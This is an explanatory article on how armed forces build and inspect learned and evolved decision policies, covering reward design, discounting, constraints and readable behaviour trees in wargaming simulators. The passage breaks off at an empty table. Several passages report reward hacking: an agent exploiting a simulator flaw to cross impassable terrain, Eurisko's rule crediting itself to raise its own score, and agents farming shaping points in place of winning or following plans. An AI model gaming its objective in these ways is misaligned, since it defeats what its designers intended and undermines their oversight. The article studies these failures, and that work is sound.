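# Inspecting and predicting the behaviour of learned and evolved decision policies in military systems

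## What are learned and evolved decision policies, and where do armed forces use them?

A decision policy is a rule that assigns an action to what a system observes. A thermostat has one, and so does software that releases a decoy when a missile warning sounds. People still write most military policies by hand, but researchers can also produce them with machine learning or simulated evolution. With either method, a person specifies how to score behaviour and a computer searches for a rule that scores well. Nobody writes the rule, so there is no author to ask why it acted as it did or what it will do in a new situation.

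### One engagement, three routes to a policy

*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes a mission called TigerClaw, in which a brigade must cross a wadi (a desert watercourse) that has only a few crossing points, defeat the force on the far side and hold certain ground. The team built the mission in two simulators, which are programs that compute the results when units move and shoot. One was a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, and the other was OpSim, a military planning tool.

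The state is everything the simulator keeps track of at a given moment, such as each unit's position and damage. A unit can usually access only part of the state, called its observation. In OpSim the observation was a list of 17 items, including the unit's own damage, its ammunition, its distance from the goal and the enemy units within range of its sensors. An action is something the unit can do next. OpSim offered twelve, including moving forward, halting, firing and calling for supporting fire. The policy takes in the observation, returns an action, and repeats this until the battle ends.

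The oldest way to make a policy is to write out its rules. OpSim came with a rule-based commander, whose rules military experts drew from doctrine. For example, a unit under attack might return fire if the enemy is within range. Each rule has an author and a reason, which is convenient, but someone has to add more rules by hand whenever a new weapon or tactic appears.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is learned through practice instead of being written by a person. Van Oijen and Toubman (2021), in *Are We Machine Learning Yet?*, describe it as a branch of machine learning in which an agent explores an environment to improve its behaviour on user-defined measures. In TigerClaw the policy was a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic that takes the observation as numbers and outputs a preference among the actions. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, start at more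 or less random values, so the early choices are close to arbitrary. After a stretch of battle, the training algorithm compares the points the network earned with an estimate of what it would normally earn from the same starting point. It then adjusts the weights slightly so that actions that did better than the estimate become more likely in similar situations and the others less likely.

Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard notation. A policy is π(a | o), the probability of taking action a on observation o, and training looks for the π that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

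R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

Here Rₜ is the reward, meaning the points earned at step t, and γ is a number, at least 0 and less than 1, that makes points count for less the later they arrive. The next section discusses what should earn points.

Goecks and colleagues ran 39 simulations in parallel and collected 212,000 battles in 44 hours. They then froze the network's weights and tested it on 100 rollouts. A rollout is one simulated run of a policy from a starting situation to an end point, and analysts run many because chance can make two runs from the same start end differently. The learned commander suffered about 0.4 Blue casualties per battle on average, compared with about 4 for the doctrinal rules, and inflicted 8.4 Red casualties, compared with 5.4. It did this by committing only the most lethal companies, those with Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, and keeping the vulnerable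 ones out of contact. These results come from the OpSim simulator, on the same mission the network had trained on, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform in any other battle.

Policies can also be evolved. In *Discovering optimal strategy in tactical combat scenarios*, Masek, Lam and colleagues (2021) evolved policies for battles smaller than TigerClaw in MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which light, heavy and ranged units represent infantry, armour and artillery. Each policy was a behaviour tree, a branching diagram of conditions and actions that a controller steps through to choose what to do. The leaves of the trees came from a set of seven conditions and actions, such as "attack the closest enemy", "move to the closest ally" and "check whether an enemy base exists". They were connected by two kinds of node, one that tries its branches in order until a branch succeeds and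 another that runs them in order until a branch fails.

The evolutionary loop begins with a population of such trees. Each tree controls the Blue side in a simulated battle, and a fitness function turns the outcome, for instance the units left and their condition, into a single number. The computer uses these scores to select trees for the next generation. It keeps some unchanged and alters others by mutation, a random change to part of a tree, or crossover, which makes a new tree from pieces of two old ones. The cycle repeats until the researchers stop it. No one needs to work out why a tree did well. Masek and colleagues nevertheless evolved trees that made different types of units work as a team and use the terrain, in test battles they had designed so that the best strategy was already known.

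The loop makes progress only if a slightly altered tree usually performs slightly differently, since otherwise mutation amounts to random guessing. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020) suggests that the modular structure of behaviour trees supplies this property. The loop also normally scores a whole battle at once, whereas reinforcement learning can score individual actions along the way. Chikh Touami, Salem and Khelfi (2026), in *Hybrid Genetic Programming and Q-Learning for Behavior Tree Evolution*, regard the single final score as a limitation and combine evolution with a form of reinforcement learning, again in MicroRTS.

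Whether a policy is learned or evolved does not determine its form or how readable it is. Masek and colleagues attribute the readability of their results to the use of a tree, not to evolution. Evolution can also set the weights of a neural network, and van Oijen and Toubman mention a commercial editor whose learning algorithm picks among rules.

### Where armed forces use them

The least dangerous use is as a simulated opponent. Human role-players are expensive, so training simulators contain software-driven units called computer-generated forces for trainees to fight. Capable ones have existed for some time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRL-Funded AI Beats Fighter Pilots in Simulated Dogfights* describes Alpha, which grew out of a US Air Force attempt to improve the adversaries in its simulation software. Alpha did well against experienced pilots in simulated battles. It used fuzzy logic,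 a set of rules that work with degrees of "close" or "fast" instead of a plain yes or no.

Learned opponents have been slow to enter everyday training. In 2021, van Oijen and Toubman of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre found no mention of machine learning on the websites of the main simulation packages. They attributed this largely to researchers building their own simulated world for each study, which produces policies that run nowhere else. They hoped that within five to ten years military operators would be training simulated forces by themselves.

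The US Marine Corps' university has scheduled a "Mindgame" tournament from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027 (Harper, 2026). Service members, government civilians and contractors will play the commercial wargame Command Professional Edition against an AI opponent from the company Strategy Robot. According to the official message, the opponent has no script and uses computational game theory to adjust its strategy during the game. This suggests that the policy does some of its searching during play and not only beforehand. The Corps presents the event as an experiment, calling it a "pathway" towards using such agents in wargaming. Top Aces (2025), a company that flies F-16s as mock enemies, has announced an AI-driven wingman for its training flights. The wingman exists only in software, and the announcement is a vendor's statement about a training product.

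Armed forces use wargames to try out plans, concepts and purchases. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), lists finding tactics that make better use of existing equipment among the goals. Course-of-action analysis more narrowly compares ways to carry out one mission, and a learned Red side is useful there because it may find a response that the planners had not considered. Chance, Pender and colleagues built such a Red side for a Dstl project, described in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*. After 17,587 training battles, it won 91% of the time in an air-strike scenario against a stronger Blue force.

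That result came from RET, a fairly simple simulator that doesn't model fuel, fatigue, morale or experience. The same team also trained a policy in a more detailed simulator from the Command family, which ran about 85 steps a second across three copies, compared with about 735 across 128 copies of RET. Reinforcement learning needs millions of steps, so developers are always tempted to train in the less detailed simulator.

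The United States Air Force has made more progress in using AI to support wargames than in using it to play them. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) reports that a two-week game with more than 150 participants, which ended on 27 March 2026, was the first to use WarMatrix. The system speeds up analysis and records decisions, while people keep the central role in planning and in judging outcomes. The service is still planning its use of software that plays the sides. Losey's *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (2026) reports a talk on 30 November by Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis. He said that the service intends to apply AI tools to both Blue and Red. A request to industry a year earlier had asked for agents that could represent every entity in a game.

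Decision support uses the same techniques in the command post rather than in studies, to help a commander who faces a real enemy and has little time. The best documented case of 2026 is COA-GPT, which generates and compares courses of action. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes it as an experimental testbed at a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. COA-GPT relies on generative AI, which raises separate questions covered in a later section. For policies of the TigerClaw kind, OpSim already connects to command software that the U.S. Army has fielded, but the learned commander itself was a research prototype.

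A policy that controls a vehicle acts directly on the world. Saab (2025) announced that Centaur, an AI agent from the company Helsing, had taken control of a Gripen E fighter during three flights, the first on 28 May 2025. Centaur carried out manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire, but the pilot kept control of the trigger. Breaking Defense reported that its opponent on the third flight was a real Gripen D. According to Army Recognition, Helsing had trained Centaur by reinforcement learning, with the agent playing against itself in simulators. In the United States, Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes missile-evasion agents that flew on the X-62A, a modified F-16. A later section examines the X-62A's tests.

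These were flight tests, reported mainly by the manufacturers, and neither company describes combat use. Policies are also distinct from the learned image recognition that many weapons now carry. A network may label an object as a tank, but a separate rule, the policy, uses that label to decide whether to fire, and it may be a single handwritten line of code.

### Foreseeing and understanding

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes two qualities that people want in military AI. Predictability is how well people can foresee what a system will do, and understandability is how well they can explain why it does it. The two often go together, but one does not guarantee the other.

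The learned commander in TigerClaw shows that a policy can be fairly predictable, at least in familiar situations, and still opaque. Anyone who has watched its rollouts can forecast that, in that mission, the tanks and fighting vehicles will advance and the vulnerable units will hang back. But the network's weights don't show why, and Masek and colleagues consider it virtually impossible for a human to discern a network's behaviour from them.

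A policy can also be readable but hard to predict. Goecks and colleagues describe the rule-based systems of the 1980s, whose rules could all be read but often interacted unpredictably as their number grew, until nobody could maintain the whole system. The outcome also depends on the opponent. Masek and colleagues cite a 2011 StarCraft competition in which the program Skynet was superior to UAlbertaBot, UAlbertaBot to AIUR, and AIUR to Skynet, so even someone who fully understood one of these programs could not have predicted whether it would win without knowing which program it faced.

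Both properties matter even when a policy performs well, most immediately to engineers. In early experiments, Goecks and colleagues found that their agent was sending armour across impassable terrain because a flaw in the simulator allowed it. They warn that such exploits often go undetected during training and are found only when somebody examines the finished policy. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that failures in service are also harder to diagnose when a system provides no explanations.

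Operators need to know when to rely on a policy. An article in The Forge, an Australian Defence publication, describes two kinds of error, in which people defer to automated systems that seem authoritative or ignore systems that are opaque or occasionally wrong. Predictability alone would help a lot. A pilot who knows in which situations an agent flies badly can take over in time without understanding its weights.

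Whoever decides to field a system has a harder problem, because nobody can test it in every condition. The same assurance framework calls for predictability, in the form of extensive validation across many scenarios, including hostile ones. Understanding how a system works may not fill the gaps between tests. According to *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), many existing systems may never become transparent, and systems that come with explanations can be just as opaque in practice as those without. It recommends building trust through training and use instead. This seems reasonable for conditions that resemble the training, but much less so for the first day of a war against an enemy who has prepared surprises.

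Understanding a system's conclusions matters most when someone must take responsibility for harm. The Forge notes that military doctrine expects commanders to justify their decisions, which is hard if they cannot explain the conclusion they acted on. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons and law, goes further and proposes a legal requirement that would prohibit some forms of system functioning. Goodman and colleagues judged explainability "desirable rather than essential" for wargames, where staff can replay a surprising tactic as often as they like and reject it if it makes no sense.

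## How do objectives such as casualty counts shape the actions chosen?

Fitness functions and rewards are both objective functions, formulas that score behaviour. Masek and colleagues used one of the simplest for their evolved behaviour trees:

fitness = Blue hit points − Red hit points + constant

A unit's hit points are the damage it can take before the simulator removes it. The formula adds up the hit points each side has left when the battle ends. The constant equals the starting hit points of the stronger side and keeps the score from falling below zero.

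In a battle where the constant is 20, the search might compare two plans. Plan A destroys Red completely but leaves Blue with only 4 points, so it scores 4 − 0 + 20 = 24. Plan B is more careful and leaves Blue with 10 points and Red with 8, so it scores 10 − 8 + 20 = 22. The search keeps Plan A because its score is higher.

A staff that cares more about its own troops might multiply Blue's points by 2. A then scores 8 − 0 + 20 = 28 and B scores 20 − 8 + 20 = 32, so the search keeps B instead. For a general weight w on Blue's points, the plans tie when 4w = 10w − 8, and B wins when w is above 4/3. The original formula implicitly uses a weight of 1, which values a Blue point the same as a Red one.

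Suppose that Plan A also kills three civilians. Its score stays at 24, because the formula has no term for civilians. If the designers deduct c points for each civilian death, A scores 24 − 3c and falls below B once c exceeds 2/3. That threshold applies only to this battle. A plan that destroyed Red and left Blue with all 20 points would score 40, and if it also killed three civilians, it would still beat B until the penalty per death passed 6. A designer can set the penalty so high that no military gain outweighs a death, but heavy penalties cause other problems.

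Designers can easily leave a term out of the reward by accident. Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, warn that units rewarded for eliminating enemies, but not for avoiding casualties or completing objectives, may put killing ahead of everything else. Hit points are only a proxy for casualties. They measure damage to units, so a tank that can absorb more fire than an infantry squad counts for more in the total, regardless of how many people are in each.

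How losses are added up also affects which trades count as gains. *TABX* (2026), a fast battle simulator for training groups of agents, sets the reward at each step to the change in the average health of one's own units minus the change in the enemy's. Summed over the battle, this again gives a difference between the two sides, but averaging gives each loss more weight for the smaller force. If two Blue tanks meet five identical Red ones, losing a Blue tank lowers Blue's total reward by 1/2 and destroying a Red one raises it by 1/5. Trading one Blue tank for two Reds therefore lowers the total by 1/10, even though Red loses more tanks.

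### An optimum nobody expected

A person can check the sums for two plans by hand, but a search compares thousands and may choose one that nobody had pictured. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes an early case, a program written by Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford. In 1981 Eurisko designed a fleet for the national championship of Traveller, a futuristic war game in which each player spent an imaginary budget of one trillion credits on warships. Each ship involved about fifty decisions, such as the thickness of its armour. Eurisko simulated about 10,000 battles, adjusting its designs as it went.

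Most of the human players used about 20 agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and thickly armoured, with many small weapons. In its first battle it lost 50 ships and sank 19, which left it with 46 ships against one. Most opponents surrendered within minutes.

A casualty-difference formula that counted ships instead of hit points would score Eurisko's victory in Traveller lower than not fighting. Eurisko's side had 76 more ships than its opponent before the battle (96 − 20) and 45 more after it (46 − 1). In that game only the surviving fleet mattered, so the 50 ships Eurisko lost did not count against it.

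Eurisko also came up with a tiny unarmed ship, so agile that hardly any enemy could hit it. The idea arose in a simulated battle in which a lifeboat survived round after round while the rest of its fleet was destroyed. For 1982 the organisers changed the rules and announced the final version only about a week before the tournament, but Eurisko won again. The organisers then told Lenat that they would end the tournament if he won a third time, and he withdrew.

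People dispute how much of this was the program's doing. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%. He ran the program overnight, and in the morning he encouraged its promising ideas and weeded out the faulty ones. Sceptics suspect that his share was larger, partly because he kept the source code to himself. Some add that any fast simulator might have found a winning fleet, because players largely decided the game when they designed their fleets. Even if the sceptics are right about the credit, the fleet would still be an example of optimising against the rules as written, which the other players had not done so thoroughly.

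Eurisko's internal scoring had a similar weakness. The program gave each rule of thumb a score called Worth, and Lenat noticed one rule whose Worth kept climbing. The rule only found the most highly rated new concepts and entered its own name as their creator.

### Losses that come later

In reinforcement learning, the discount factor γ makes the timing of a loss matter as well as its size. If γ is 0.99 per step, a loss 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of its full value.

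Discounting can reverse a decision. Suppose an attack gains 4 points at once but exposes a company to a loss of 10 points 100 steps later. With γ at 0.99, the discounted total is 4 − 3.7 = 0.3, so the policy with the best total attacks, and its side ends up 6 points worse off. With γ at 0.999, the later loss counts as about 9 points, so the policy with the best total does not attack.

Developers discount future rewards because this keeps the total reward finite when a battle has no fixed end, and because training is steadier when distant, uncertain rewards weigh less. But the discount factor γ applies per step, and the length of a step is a technical setting of the simulator. A hundred steps could be two minutes of combat or two hours. Halving the step length to get smoother movement, without changing γ, therefore makes the policy more short-sighted.

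The effect of the discount rate also depends on what the reward measures. Toubman (2020), in *Calculated Moves*, a doctoral thesis on simulated air combat, describes how Ma and colleagues rewarded a simulated fighter at every step for having a good position relative to its opponent. Toubman points out that, depending on the discount rate, such a reward might keep the agent from ever trying a defensive manoeuvre that gives up position now to set up a missile shot later. Ma and colleagues did not report the rate they used.

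### Points for progress

A reward that arrives only at the end of a battle is sparse. It is unambiguous, since winning is what the designers want, but an untrained policy may fight for a very long time before its first win, and until then it has no success to learn from. Designers therefore often add points for intermediate steps that seem to lead towards victory, which is called reward shaping.

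A policy can collect intermediate points without winning. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) uses a reward of 10 points for a victory plus small amounts for orders that look useful, including 0.6 for each order to attack a tile that an enemy occupies, whether or not the attack does any damage. Ignoring discounting, seventeen of these attack orders are worth more than winning the game. The paper acknowledges that the extra terms may not rank policies in the same order as their win rates.

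*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) describes training a squad of video-game characters under different instructions, one of which was to retreat. About 1.6 million steps into an early run, the squad and its scripted opponent were both retreating. The squad kept earning shaping rewards without any combat, and its learning collapsed. To fix this, the developers stopped giving the retreat instruction against opponents that tended to retreat.

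Developers who watch only the reward curve may miss such a failure. In *AGAMOTTO* (2026), a simulated friendly squad trained for nearly four hours, at 50 times normal speed, on a mission to destroy an enemy unit. The rewards levelled off, which usually means learning is complete, but the squad never destroyed the enemy. Changing the training settings raised the rewards a little but still did not produce a successful attack.

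Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of bonus never changes which policy is best. The designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, for instance 1 if Blue holds a certain hill and 0 if it does not. Whenever the battle moves from state s to state s′, the policy receives an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole battle these extras cancel, because each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, and discounting makes the two amounts equal. If the potential at the end is zero, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which no action can affect. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

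A flat bonus of 1 for every arrival on the hill can change the best policy, because a unit could walk on and off the hill repeatedly and collect the point each time. With the potential-based bonus, each departure takes back what the arrival earned. Ng and colleagues also proved that for any bonus without the potential-based form, there is some problem in which adding it changes the best policy. Such a bonus might still do no harm in a particular battle, but the designer has no guarantee.

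Under the theorem, a potential-based bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but training rarely finds that policy, so the bonus can still have a large effect on what training produces. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) used such a bonus in Generals.io, an online game about capturing territory. The potential rose as the agent's land, army and castles grew relative to the opponent's. Without the bonus, the agent settled into almost constant attack, which experienced players could fend off. With it, the agent built up an advantage first and avoided needless risks, and it won 71.9% of its games against the version without the bonus.

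A second limit appears when both sides learn. *MiniHedgemony*, a Stanford student project by Wang and Soatto, cites work by Devlin and Kudenko on this case. Potential-based bonuses preserve a game's equilibria, the combinations of policies from which no side gains by changing only its own. But a game may have several equilibria, and the bonus can affect which one the players reach, for better or worse.

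### Rewarding a good shot that misses

An experiment in Toubman's thesis addresses a different problem, caused by chance. Two simulated fighters learned to beat a single scripted opponent through dynamic scripting, which builds a script from handwritten rules and, after every encounter, raises or lowers the weight of each rule it used. In the simulator, a missile that reaches its target after flying up to 50 km is certain to destroy it. The probability falls to 0.9 at 63 km, 0.1 at 71 km and zero at 80 km.

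Suppose a fighter manoeuvres well and fires with a 90% chance of a kill, but the missile fails. If the learner is rewarded only for winning, the rules that led to this shot may lose weight. A lucky hit from a shot with a 10% chance strengthens the rules behind a poor decision. Luck would average out over enough encounters, but the learner changes its behaviour after each one.

Toubman compared three reward functions:

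- BIN-REWARD gives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise.
- DOMAIN-REWARD also grades the result. A win earns at least 0.75, and more if it was quick and used few missiles. A loss earns up to 0.25, depending on how long the team survived and how many missiles it fired.
- AA-REWARD ignores winning and pays for the quality of the shots. A missile that reaches its target earns its probability of a kill, multiplied by whatever remains of a pot that starts at 1, and the encounter continues as if the missile had failed.

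Toubman's AA-REWARD in effect replaces the random outcome of each missile shot with its probability of a kill. For example, a first missile with a kill probability of 0.1 earns 0.1 and leaves 0.9 of the reward available. A second with a kill probability of 0.8 earns 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The total, 0.82, is the chance that at least one of the two missiles would have destroyed the target, 1 − 0.9 × 0.2. The opponent's missiles reduce the same available reward, so a team's reward amounts to its chance of making the first kill.

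Each reward function was used in 150 training runs in each of four scenarios. The average final win rate was 63.5% with BIN-REWARD, 62.5% with DOMAIN-REWARD and 71.5% with AA-REWARD. The 12.6% improvement over BIN-REWARD that Toubman reports for AA-REWARD is relative; the difference is 8 percentage points. Agents trained with AA-REWARD improved at about the same pace as the others at first, but kept improving after the others had slowed down.

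The failure of DOMAIN-REWARD is surprising, since it contained the most tactical knowledge. Toubman attributes it to the extra terms for time and missiles and takes it as a sign of how hard rewards are to design. A more specific cause may be the learning rule, which turns a reward r into a weight change of 100 × (r − 0.5) but never lets the change fall below −25. Since a loss under DOMAIN-REWARD earned at most 0.25, every loss produced a change of −25, just as under BIN-REWARD, and the grading of losses had no effect. Wins raised the weights by 25 to 50 instead of always by 50, so the main effect of DOMAIN-REWARD was probably that the learner learned less from wins.

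These were simulated encounters against a scripted opponent, and Toubman cautions that three reward functions are too few to separate the effects of frequent rewards from those of stable ones. The results do show that rewarding the decision instead of its outcome can help when luck plays a large part. This requires knowing the probability that a missile will hit, which is specified in a simulator but much harder to obtain for a real missile fired at a manoeuvring, jamming opponent.

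### Heavier penalties for losses

Armed forces want to lose fewer people, so designers may penalise losses more heavily, but this can teach a policy to avoid fighting. Suppose a victory is worth 1 point, a defeat −L points and a refusal to fight 0. If the chance of winning is p, fighting has a higher expected score than refusing only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). This threshold is one half when L = 1, two thirds when L = 2 and four fifths when L = 4. A policy at the start of training loses most of its battles, so it may learn to stay away from the enemy before it can learn how to win.

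*TABX* reports that its simulator's reward of −1 for defeat often makes agents avoid combat. To discourage this, the simulator counts it as a defeat for the learning side if time runs out while both sides are equally healthy, so hiding from start to finish also earns −1.

Wang and Soatto tested heavier penalties in a strategic setting. MiniHedgemony is their simplified version of Hedgemony, a game the research organisation RAND designed to help defence planners think about spreading limited resources over uncertain futures. Two players, an attacker and a defender, choose their moves simultaneously over 20 turns. With rewards that followed the game's own scoring, the policies improved steadily for about 50 generations, and later versions consistently beat earlier ones. They then tried one variant with larger penalties for unfavourable outcomes and another with a penalty for taking actions.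 Both sides became passive, and many games ran out of time without a decision.

Their explanation is that the game already rewards caution, so the extra terms rewarded it a second time. This is plausible and agrees with the calculation above, but the evidence is thin, coming from a course project whose report gives no timeout percentages in its text. Training was also unstable without the penalties. In an earlier setup with the game's own rewards, it collapsed partway through until the students limited how fast the policy could change. Some of the passivity may therefore be a training failure that more patient experimentation would have overcome.

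Few published experiments vary the weight on casualties and record how the policy's behaviour changes. In a similar test in simulated air combat, Selmonaj and colleagues added a penalty for damaging friendly aircraft. Rewarding combat success alone gave better results, and they concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance. That conclusion depends on how performance is measured. An air force would consider a friendly aircraft shot down far worse than an enemy who escaped, and the penalty might have given better results on a measure that reflected this.

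A flip like the one from Plan A to Plan B also appears in a learned model of football. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) estimates the value of a player's possible moves from several separate terms, one of which is having the ball in the attacking third of the pitch. Raising that term's weight from 0.2 to 1.0 changed the highest-valued move from backward-right to forward-right. This required no retraining because the model stores the terms separately. An analyst could examine a combat policy in the same way if its developers had kept separate terms for casualties, ground and time from the beginning. The method does not show how a policy trained on the new weights would play, since such a policy would also get into different situations.

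### Limits instead of prices

A policy will take a penalised action whenever the gain outweighs the penalty. For conduct that should never happen, developers can impose a constraint instead.

Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Military Decision Support*, compared the two approaches. The team, from Airbus and the German armed forces, uses a battalion-level simulation called ReLeGSim to look for weaknesses in operational plans. A learned agent carries out a plan against an opponent, and the staff study where the plan fails. The agent has to follow the plan for this to work, so the team first tried giving it extra rewards for staying on the designated routes. This did not work. In earlier research, they had found that agents given such rewards often prioritised collecting points over following the plan.

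The team then tried action masking, in which the software removes every action that would depart from the plan before the policy makes its choice. This worked better, but the team recognises that a mask can block good tactics that involve briefly departing from the plan, such as leaving the route to avoid a threat.

Masks suit rules about actions, such as "do not leave this corridor", because the software knows where each move leads. A rule about consequences, such as "do not kill civilians", is harder to enforce this way because the mask would have to predict which shots will kill civilians. If the sensors miss a family in a farmhouse, the mask will allow a shot at the building.

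Another option is to count the harm separately from the reward and set a limit on it. *HASARD* (2025) is a collection of video-game tasks for research on this kind of learning. In one of them, Collateral Damage, the harm is the number of neutral characters the agent kills. In the standard form of the problem, training looks for the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average harm stays at or below the limit. The designer has to decide how many deaths are tolerable, but no longer has to decide how many enemy tanks a civilian life is worth.

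A limit on average deaths can still allow a battle with many deaths. For example, a policy that kills nobody in 99 battles and ten people in the hundredth meets a limit of one death per ten battles. A constraint described as "hard" may also leave the forbidden behaviour possible. In HASARD's task about carrying too many weapons, the hard constraint is a flat cost of 10 at every step on which the agent is overloaded. The agent can still overload itself, whereas an action mask would have prevented it from doing so.

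People still have to decide what counts as a violation of a constraint, where the limit lies and what should happen when every available action breaks it. A convoy under fire in a village, for example, may have no option that is free of risk to civilians. An unconditional mask on risky actions would then leave the policy with nothing to choose, so somebody has to write the exception in advance.

### Several answers instead of one

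Designers can also keep the goals separate instead of combining them into one score. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), a study of civilian trucks, gives the usual definitions. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, and moving along the front improves one objective only by worsening another.

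Plans A and B are both on such a front, since A destroys more of Red and B saves more of Blue. Add a Plan C that leaves Blue with 6 points and Red with 5. Neither A nor B dominates C, so it is on the front as well. But no weight on Blue's points will select C, because A scores higher than C at any weight below 2.5 and B scores higher than C at any weight above 0.75. A commander who needs 6 points of Blue strength to hold a bridge afterwards, and wants to do as much damage as possible within that limit, would choose C, but would never find it by only varying the weights.

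Raj, McKendrick and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Balanced Wargames*, produced fronts for both sides of a simple air-defence game. They evolved one population of attack plans, with settings including the number of each type of target and their speed, and one of defence plans, with settings including the number of launchers and the range at which they engaged. The populations evolved in turns, a few generations at a time, and each plan fought every plan on the opposing side. Each side's first objective was to spend less than its opponent. The second was based on damage to the defenders rather than casualties, and the attackers tried to maximise this damage while the defenders tried to minimise it.

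The process produced 13 attack plans and 24 defence plans, which makes 312 possible games. To decide who won each game, the researchers weighted money and damage equally for the attackers but counted only damage for the defenders. The defence won 302 games by the attackers' standard, while the attack won 249 by the defenders' standard. In 239 games (76.6%), each side lost by its own standard.

The researchers then adjusted the two trade-offs, without changing the games, until 94 games went clearly to each side and 124 remained in disagreement. This suited their aim of designing a fair wargame, but it means they chose the weights to make the totals even, and a commander need not share them. An optimiser also set the costs so that neither side would start with an advantage. It assigned 304 to a fast target and 23 to a high-altitude one, so a planner could not read the "economic" axis as money.

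A Pareto front lets people choose the weights after they see the available options, which is better than guessing them before training. They still have to choose, and the front shows only the objectives that somebody included. If nobody included civilian deaths as an objective, Plan A, with its three dead, would be on the front and look as good as before.

Möbius and colleagues suggest that fronts could give commanders a range of plans, each with a different balance between mission success, casualties, collateral damage and resources. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) gives a fictional example of such a choice, in which a commander sends an uncrewed ground vehicle to evacuate a casualty under fire. The vehicle offers a direct route, which gets the patient to surgery soonest but is easy to target, and a partly covered off-road route with a moderate risk of detection. The commander tries out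 changes, such as a different speed, before choosing a route.

That exchange takes time, which may be available during an evacuation but not when a missile is incoming. For policies that must act within seconds, someone has to choose the point on the Pareto front in advance, for a situation they can only imagine.

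## Can a policy be built so that people can read its logic?

People who set an objective before a search will want to check how the resulting policy pursues it. If the policy is a neural network, they can check little except its behaviour. They can instead confine the search to policies in a form that people can read, such as a tree of conditions and actions or a list of if-then rules. Researchers call these interpretable policies.

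### One decision in a behaviour tree

Masek, Lam and colleagues evolved behaviour trees for the strategy game MicroRTS using only seven kinds of leaf, which they listed in full in *Evolving behaviour trees for automated discovery of novel combat strategy* (2019). Three are checks: whether any enemy unit is on the map, whether a friendly unit is within two tiles, and whether an enemy base exists. Four are orders: attack the closest enemy, attack the closest enemy base, move to the closest friendly unit, or wait. Each leaf returns success or failure, and an order to attack fails only when no target is left.

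Of the nodes that connect the leaves, a sequence stops at the first branch that fails, so it works like "and", and a selector stops at the first that succeeds, so it works like "otherwise". A small tree, made up for illustration, might look like this:

```
Selector
    Sequence (attack)
        Is any enemy unit on the map?
        Is a friendly unit within two tiles?
        Attack the closest enemy
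    Sequence (regroup)
        Is any enemy unit on the map?
        Move to the closest friendly unit
    Attack the closest enemy base
```

Suppose an artillery unit stands five tiles from the nearest friendly tank while three enemies are alive. The selector starts with the attack sequence. The enemy check succeeds, but the check for a friendly unit fails because the tank is too far away, so the sequence returns failure. The selector moves on to the regroup sequence. Its enemy check succeeds, and the unit receives the order to move towards the tank. This counts as a success, so the selector stops before it reaches the attack on the base.

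Once the tank is within two tiles, the same tree orders an attack. When no enemies are left, both sequences fail at their first check and the unit attacks the base. The policy is to stay together while enemies remain and then destroy the base. If the artillery moves back, a reader can trace that order to the check that failed.

Behaviour trees come from computer games, whose designers wanted a readable way to specify how characters behave. Masek and colleagues note that the Norwegian army has used handwritten trees for the battle drills of simulated troops.

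### Two million battles

Masek and colleagues used genetic programming, which evolves programs or trees, to arrange the leaves. Each run started with 100 random trees, at most six levels deep and with up to four branches at each node. A tree's score was the difference in hit points explained in the previous section. Even low-scoring trees kept some chance of selection, so that the search would not settle on the first tree that worked.

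A run of 20,000 generations requires two million battles. On a small map this took about seven hours, while 10,000 generations of a larger urban scenario took about 200 hours. For most scenarios the team made twelve runs with different rates of mutation and crossover, and examined the best tree from each.

They also tried three ways of stepping through a tree, which the software consults every ten units of game time:

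- In conventional stepping, the software starts from the top each time and stops at the first action that takes time to carry out. The unit then does that.
- In the pause-node version, the tree can contain a special node that stops the stepping. The unit carries out the last order before the pause, and the next consultation resumes from there.
- In node-by-node stepping, each consultation runs a single node, and the next consultation runs the next node.

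In twelve runs per method on open ground, conventional stepping lost every time, the pause node won eight and lost four, and node-by-node stepping won eight and drew four. A likely reason is that the seven leaves contain few conditions that change during a fight, so a conventional tree keeps giving a unit the same order. Node-by-node stepping makes the tree more like a timed list of orders, so a unit can alternate between attacking and moving. The team used node-by-node stepping for all the battles in the table.

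| Battle | Forces | What the best trees did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
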